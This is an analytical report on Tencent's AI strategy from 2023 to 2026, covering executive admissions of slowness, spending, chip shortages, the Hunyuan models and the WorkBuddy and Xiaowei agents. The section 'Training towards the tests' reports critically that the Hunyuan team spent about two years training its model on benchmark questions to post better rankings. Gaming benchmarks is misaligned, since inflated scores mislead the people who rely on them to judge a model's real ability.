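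Analysts at the banks became more optimistic, though few had been pessimistic before. Ronald Keung and colleagues at Goldman Sachs wrote before the results that WeChat had historically helped Tencent catch up after a late start, and sometimes overtake the first company in a market. Jiong Shao of Barclays raised the target price for Tencent's US-traded shares from $66 to $88 and described the chip purchases as a foundation for growth in cloud services and AI, according to TipRanks' *Tencent price target raised to $88 from $66 at Barclays*. UBS raised its target from HK$593 in February to HK$676 the day after the results and HK$710 in May. But UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* also show that it had recommended buying the shares since February 2023, and had raised its target from HK$418 to HK$588 during 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

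Opinion of Tencent changed mainly among investors and journalists. The fund manager Walter Scott wrote in *Tencent Holdings* that until recently many investors had seen the company as "something of an AI laggard". Morningstar changed its view least, raising its valuation by 1% to HK$710 because it expected more revenue from advertising and cloud services. The new figure was almost the same as in 2023, when the press was calling Tencent a laggard.

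### Vindication or a change of strategy

Tencent had arguably been right all along. In *Two Lessons from My Visit to Tencent Cloud*, Towson argued that Tencent was following its standard "fast follower" strategy, an idea similar to Zhu Xiaohu's. He added that Tencent can see what Chinese users do on their phones all day, so it can tell when a new kind of product is catching on. Some of what Tencent's executives had said in 2023 and 2024 also proved correct. Good models became widely available, as Liu Yuhong had more or less predicted, and WeChat's audience remained valuable. Waiting also saved money, because Tencent had spent less than some rivals on promoting a chatbot before R1 changed the market.

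Still, Tencent could have benefited from R1 without being late. If it had released a consumer app in 2023 and built up an audience, it could have added R1 just as easily and offered it to many more people. Yuanbao was rescued by a model that another company had trained and given away, which neither Ma nor Lau had counted on in their earlier arguments.

Tencent also abandoned much of the approach it had defended. An insider told Jiemian that the company had long treated large models as a defensive investment, because it was unsure they would make money, and had kept its marketing modest. In early 2025 it advertised a separate chatbot more aggressively than its rivals did. Deng's *Chinese tech giant Tencent restructures AI product portfolio as competition heats up* cites Zhang Yi, chief analyst at the consultancy iiMedia, who described the reorganisation as a shift in strategy. In March 2025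 Lau still called AI a "growth multiplier" for existing businesses, but now also called it "a new growth driver".

Tencent's strategy had begun to change before R1. The company bought most of its new chips in the last quarter of 2024, and Dolphin dates the end of Tencent's "watch and follow" attitude to the same period. Tencent's managers therefore deserve some credit for preparing, and R1 gave them a much better product to promote than they would otherwise have had. On balance, though, opinion improved more because Tencent changed its strategy than because it had been patient beforehand.

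Ma was personally involved in the change. Dolphin wrote that the last product to get this much support from Ma and the whole company was WeChat. In his foreword to a 2025 Tencent report, Ma wrote that he immersed himself in AI every day and that the company was updating Hunyuan and Yuanbao almost weekly or even daily, a much faster pace than he had defended in 2023.

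## Why the criticism returned in 2026 and what Ma conceded

The favourable opinion of early 2025 lasted less than a year. Huang (2026), in *From increasing spending to WeChat Agent, the market is waiting for Tencent's*, reported that Tencent's shares had been falling since October and closed at HK$550.5 on 18 March 2026. Morningstar had valued them at HK$710 a year earlier. 吴 (2026), in *腾讯做AI，慢了么？*, an article in the business magazine Caijing, reported that by June the company had lost more than 25% of its market value since January and investors were openly asking whether it had been slow in AI. By then Ma had largely stopped disputing the criticism.

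### Ma's admissions

At a staff meeting on 26 January 2026, Ma admitted that Tencent had been slow and that its AI infrastructure was weak. According to Sun, he said the company had realised during its 2025 reorganisation that infrastructure might be the core problem. He also told staff that AI was the only part of Tencent currently worth heavy investment. But he kept some of the old defence, saying that same month that Tencent had its own considerations and its own pace in AI (何, 2026, *三年态度大变，对于AI马化腾不想再等了*).

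Ma went further at the shareholder meeting on 13 May, saying that a year earlier "we thought we were on the boat, then we found it was leaking". The South China Morning Post opened its report with the remark, which PulseAugur's *Tencent misses Q1 revenue targets, bets on new AI model for growth* reproduces. This admission was more damaging because it referred to May 2025, when investors had just come round to Tencent. Ma was in effect saying that the recovery had been less solid than it looked.

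The meeting took place on the same day that Tencent reported quarterly revenue of 196.5 billion yuan and net profit of 58.1 billion, both below analysts' forecasts. Reuters' *Tencent profit misses forecasts as higher spend offsets gaming gains* noted that ByteDance and Alibaba had a reputation for being more aggressive in AI.

Ma sounded most urgent on 11 November, in the online session that Tencent's leaders hold with staff each company anniversary. He said that the AI wave had arrived, that employees could not sit and admire it, and that even preparing now was a bit late, according to 证券时报's *腾讯谋变！马化腾：AI大浪已打来，不能还坐着欣赏* (2026). In 2023 he had told shareholders that a month's delay hardly mattered. He also told staff in the anniversary session that Tencent was running an asset-heavy business for the first time and had to change its finances and organisation accordingly. The speech set off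 a rumour that Tencent would dismiss half its staff, because managers had compared half the workforce to an army guarding existing businesses and half to a navy exploring new ones. A person close to the company denied the rumour.

Ma spoke of what "we" had got wrong, and most critics also wrote about the company. *马化腾第四次改腾讯AI航道*, published by 钛媒体 ten days after the speech, focused on Ma himself. It counted this as the fourth time he had changed Tencent's course in AI and said the boss bears primary responsibility. That is fair on timing, since Ma had publicly defended the slow pace. He is less directly responsible for how engineers trained the model, though pressure from management also affected the training.

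### What the cash giveaway did for Yuanbao

In December 2025, Doubao had 155 million weekly users, DeepSeek's own app had 81.6 million and Yuanbao had 20.8 million, according to QuestMobile figures reported by Sun.

Tencent responded by giving away 1 billion yuan in cash through Yuanbao over the Spring Festival holiday in February, hoping to repeat the success of a similar WeChat promotion years before. It tied the giveaway to a new feature that let groups chat with an AI. Yuanbao's daily users passed 50 million at one point, Huang reported, and its monthly users reached 114 million. However, WeChat, Tencent's largest app, restricted the giveaway's links, which made the promotion harder to spread there.

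According to 吴, only about half of the new users stayed, because people formed few real social ties inside Yuanbao. In March the app had 57.3 million monthly users, compared with 345 million for Doubao, 166 million for Alibaba's Qianwen and 127 million for DeepSeek. A member of Tencent's strategy department told 吴 that outsiders had expected something impressive from the company but had seen how dated its methods were.

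Yuanbao had still narrowed Doubao's lead in relative terms. Doubao was on about fifty times as many devices as Yuanbao in January 2025 and had six times as many monthly users in March 2026. But the absolute gap had grown to nearly 290 million people, and Qianwen, a much newer app, had overtaken Yuanbao, moving it from third place to fourth.

Lau said in March that the promotion had met the company's expectations. In November he told analysts that the investment in Yuanbao had fallen short of expectations and that Tencent had cut its spending on the app, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). His November assessment fits the user numbers better.

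### Training towards the tests

The most serious new criticism was 吴's report that the Hunyuan team had for about two years trained the model specifically for the questions in benchmark tests. The team was under pressure from Tencent's management and from competition with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. One engineer on the team said that it had at times put too many resources into the wrong work in order to have good rankings to report to its superiors.

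A benchmark is a small sample of the things people might ask a model to do. If a team trains a model on those questions, or on close imitations of them, the model can score higher without getting better at anything else. Researchers call this overfitting, and 吴 compares such a model to a student who learns by rote and cannot apply the knowledge.

吴's account relies heavily on unnamed employees, but Tencent's public statements are consistent with it. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist, said in June that practical usefulness mattered more than "gaming the rankings", according to Zheng and Liao.

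This weakens Tencent's 2024 claim that it had caught up. The favourable SuperCLUE ranking of April 2024 may be sound, because it came at about the time the practice began. Later scores from that year are more doubtful. 吴 adds that Chinese AI companies commonly did the same. If so, Hunyuan's rank among Chinese models was probably less distorted than its raw scores.

The account also weakens the case for serving internal teams first. Liu Yuhong, who then led Hunyuan, had argued that feedback from these teams would improve the main model. Tencent had that feedback, but the model team was working towards something else. 吴 found that product teams were unhappy with Hunyuan, and that staff in the cloud business and elsewhere were anxious in late 2025 that the company had no model to match its size.

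### The rebuild under Yao

Tencent announced Yao's appointment in December 2025. He was in his late twenties, had a doctorate from Princeton and had worked at OpenAI on agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks). He reported to the company's top decision-making group, made up of Ma, Lau and about ten other executives with an average age above 50. After looking into Hunyuan's history, he told the group what had gone wrong, including that real ability had been sacrificed for test scores. 吴 notes that Tencent's managers usually avoid such blunt reviews of failed projects.

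Tencent had already begun to move scattered resources into new departments for AI infrastructure, data and computing platforms. In February 2026 it rebuilt its systems for pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and for reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and reward. Yao also intervened when a team held more chips than it needed, and helped recruit researchers and engineers from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and Anthropic.

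Yao played down any secret behind the work, saying that the infrastructure and data had to be done well and that the algorithms were comparatively simple, according to 黄's *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会* (2026). If he is right, Ma correctly identified the problem in January, and Tencent could have fixed much of it earlier without a scientific breakthrough.

### How far a chip shortage explains the low spending

Tencent's capital expenditure in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, only about 3% more than in 2024. That was 10.5% of revenue, although Lau had promised a share in the "low teens". In March 2026 he acknowledged that spending was below the original target and blamed the supply of GPUs, the chips that train and run models.

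A chip shortage can explain only part of the gap with ByteDance. If Tencent had spent 12% or 13% of its revenue, the total would have been 90 to 98 billion yuan, or 11 to 19 billion more than it spent. ByteDance had reportedly planned to spend more than 150 billion, at least 71 billion more than Tencent spent. Even if Tencent had bought every chip in its plan, it would have closed at most about a quarter of the gap. This comparison is rough because ByteDance's figure is a reported plan, not an audited total. Tencent's plan was modest, partly because executives had said in March 2025 that the chips already bought would mostly be enough.

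Lau also said that Tencent had spent a fairly large amount on share buybacks in 2025 because it could not buy chips, Huang reported. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Tencent had already announced large buybacks in March 2025, before it complained of a shortage.

Tencent's capital expenditure then rose quickly, reaching 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 81.4 billion in the third, according to its third-quarter results. The third-quarter figure was higher than the total for 2025. 动察Beating's *腾讯还有梦想* (2026), an August commentary, said Tencent had once bought chips so slowly that the market doubted whether it wanted to compete.

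Better supply was part of the reason. Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026) reported that management had told analysts in May to expect a sharp rise in the second half of the year, as more chips designed in China became available. That supports Lau's account of 2025. But Tencent had also become willing to take more financial risk. It moved from 102.4 billion yuan of net cash in September 2025 to 13.7 billion of net debt a year later. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, reported that it would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power. Managers expected the strain to ease around 2028.

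### The replies by Tong and Yao

Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, made the fullest case for blaming the shortage. In an article for the company's internal magazine, he wrote that a severe lack of computing power across Tencent had considerably slowed model training and products, according to 郑 (2026), in *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*. He admitted that it was impossible not to feel some anxiety. 21世纪经济报道's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯AI慢了* (2026) dates the article to 25 August and says Tong wrote it with an AI.

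Tencent did face a chip shortage. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025 was only 13.0 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what it spent in the same quarter of 2026. But Tencent also chose how to use the chips it had. The company says that in the third quarter of 2026, when Tong was writing, it assigned more computing power to renting out GPUs and running models for outside customers. Its GPU rental revenue grew by more than 30%. Some of those chips may have been unsuitable for training, and cloud customers pay well, but Tencent's decision to rent out computing power means it was not simply a victim of scarcity. The shortage also doesn't explain why the Hunyuan team trained for benchmarks, since scarcity was, if anything, a reason to avoid using chips to raise test scores.

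Yao had answered the critics on 5 June, at a Tencent cloud conference where Tong asked him on stage whether the company had been slow. *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026) reported that he called AI a long-term game whose second half was just starting and compared the present to the personal computer industry of the 1970s. He did not expect ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to be the only hugely successful AI apps. He also said that setbacks were normal in early work and that the important things now were to be honest about shortcomings and patient in correcting them.

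This was a better answer than the one Ma gave in 2023, because Yao did not pretend the delay had been harmless. He had been at Tencent for about six months and had little reason to defend what came before. His forecast is hard to test, though, since people can call almost any stage of a developing technology the start of its second half. It is most persuasive where a new market has opened, as one soon did for office agents.

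### Hy3 and Hy4

In April 2026 Tencent released a preview of Hy3, the rebuilt team's first model. At 295 billion parameters, it was much smaller than the flagship models of DeepSeek and Alibaba. An employee told 吴 that Tencent had aimed for a practical model and did not want to raise expectations too high. In May The Edge Singapore judged that Hy3 still trailed Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models in coding and in its feel for language. It also pointed out that Tencent's main chatbot relied on DeepSeek, which analysts at Nomura called an important fallback if Tencent's own model never reached the top tier.

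Hy3 preview was still the second most used model of the month on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, by 10 June. Its low price helped, and developers mostly chose it for light everyday tasks, so the ranking is better evidence of good value than of leading quality.

A preview of Hy4 followed on 28 August. It has 770 billion parameters and uses about 49 billion of them for any one request. In Tencent's own blind evaluation, 163 experts judged answers to 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 preview scored 2.99 out of 4, Moonshot's Kimi K3 2.94 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 2.92, according to The News International's *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (2026). Blind judging removes one source of bias, but Tencent chose the tasks, and a lead of 0.05 points is too small to settle which model was better. Tencent said the preview was slow on complicated questions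 and sometimes rechecked answers that were already right.

The finished Hy4 came out on 4 November. Two days later it was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Agent Arena, a public leaderboard for agent tasks. 智东西 reported that it ranked first in the world among open models at release. These rankings are stronger evidence than Tencent's own test, and they cover the practical work Yao had said he wanted to improve.

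The lead was narrow and perhaps brief. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model in Tencent's test, on the same day. On 3 December that model led all open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, after the Agent Arena ranking, and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Hy4 therefore put Tencent among the leading Chinese developers, probably for the first time on trustworthy evidence, but not clearly ahead of the others.

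In a public question-and-answer session on 21 November, users asked why Tencent had not published Hy4's scores on several common benchmarks. The team replied that models now score so highly on those tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them, and that it preferred newer and harder ones, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks* (2026). That is a sensible reason, but omitting the scores leaves outsiders with fewer ways to compare Hy4 with older models. The team also said that Hy4's reasoning still took too long, that its writing needed to improve, and that the next model would be much larger.

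Lau told analysts in November that new limits on imports of advanced chips had reduced the computing power available to everyone in China and might delay the next Hunyuan model.

### WorkBuddy and WeChat's agent

Tencent's clearest success of 2026 was WorkBuddy, an agent for office work that grew out of its programming tool. In early April it had just over 200,000 weekly users, enough to lead its category in China. By early November it had more than 10 million daily users. Lau said that a week's sales, projected over a year, came to more than $500 million, over twice the revenue of Tencent Meeting.

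Tencent also believes that WorkBuddy is the most used AI product in China, measured by the amount of text its language models process. That measure favors an agent like WorkBuddy, whose figures work out to about 10 million tokens per user per day, far more than anyone would read or type in a chat. Doubao still had many more users. The income was also small compared with the cost, since new AI products reduced Tencent's adjusted operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter alone.

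Xiaowei, the agent inside WeChat, has been slower to arrive. Lau confirmed in March that Tencent was building it but gave no date, saying that WeChat's size raised privacy and security concerns and that the model had to improve first. Tencent began tests in June and planned a full release for the third quarter, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout*. Xiaowei can search, summarise chats, draft replies, and order food or book flights through WeChat's mini-programs.

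*騰訊微信測試 AI 助理 Agent 瞄準 14 億用戶生活應用* (何, 2026) reported in July that the early version took several minutes over some transactions and often needed the user to step in. Alex Yao, an analyst at JPMorgan, still thought the test gave investors enough reason to reassess Tencent's prospects in AI. Xiaowei relies less on Hunyuan than on WeLM, a separate model that Tencent built for privacy, efficiency and use inside WeChat, according to *腾讯启动微信AI智能体小微灰度测试 由定制模型WeLM驱动* (观点新媒体, 2026). It also uses DeepSeek's model for some functions.

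By November Xiaowei had 30 million daily users, more than Yuanbao had in a week the previous December, but it was still in limited testing and had missed its planned third-quarter release. WeChat had 1.449 billion monthly accounts, and Lau said Xiaowei would eventually reach all WeChat users.
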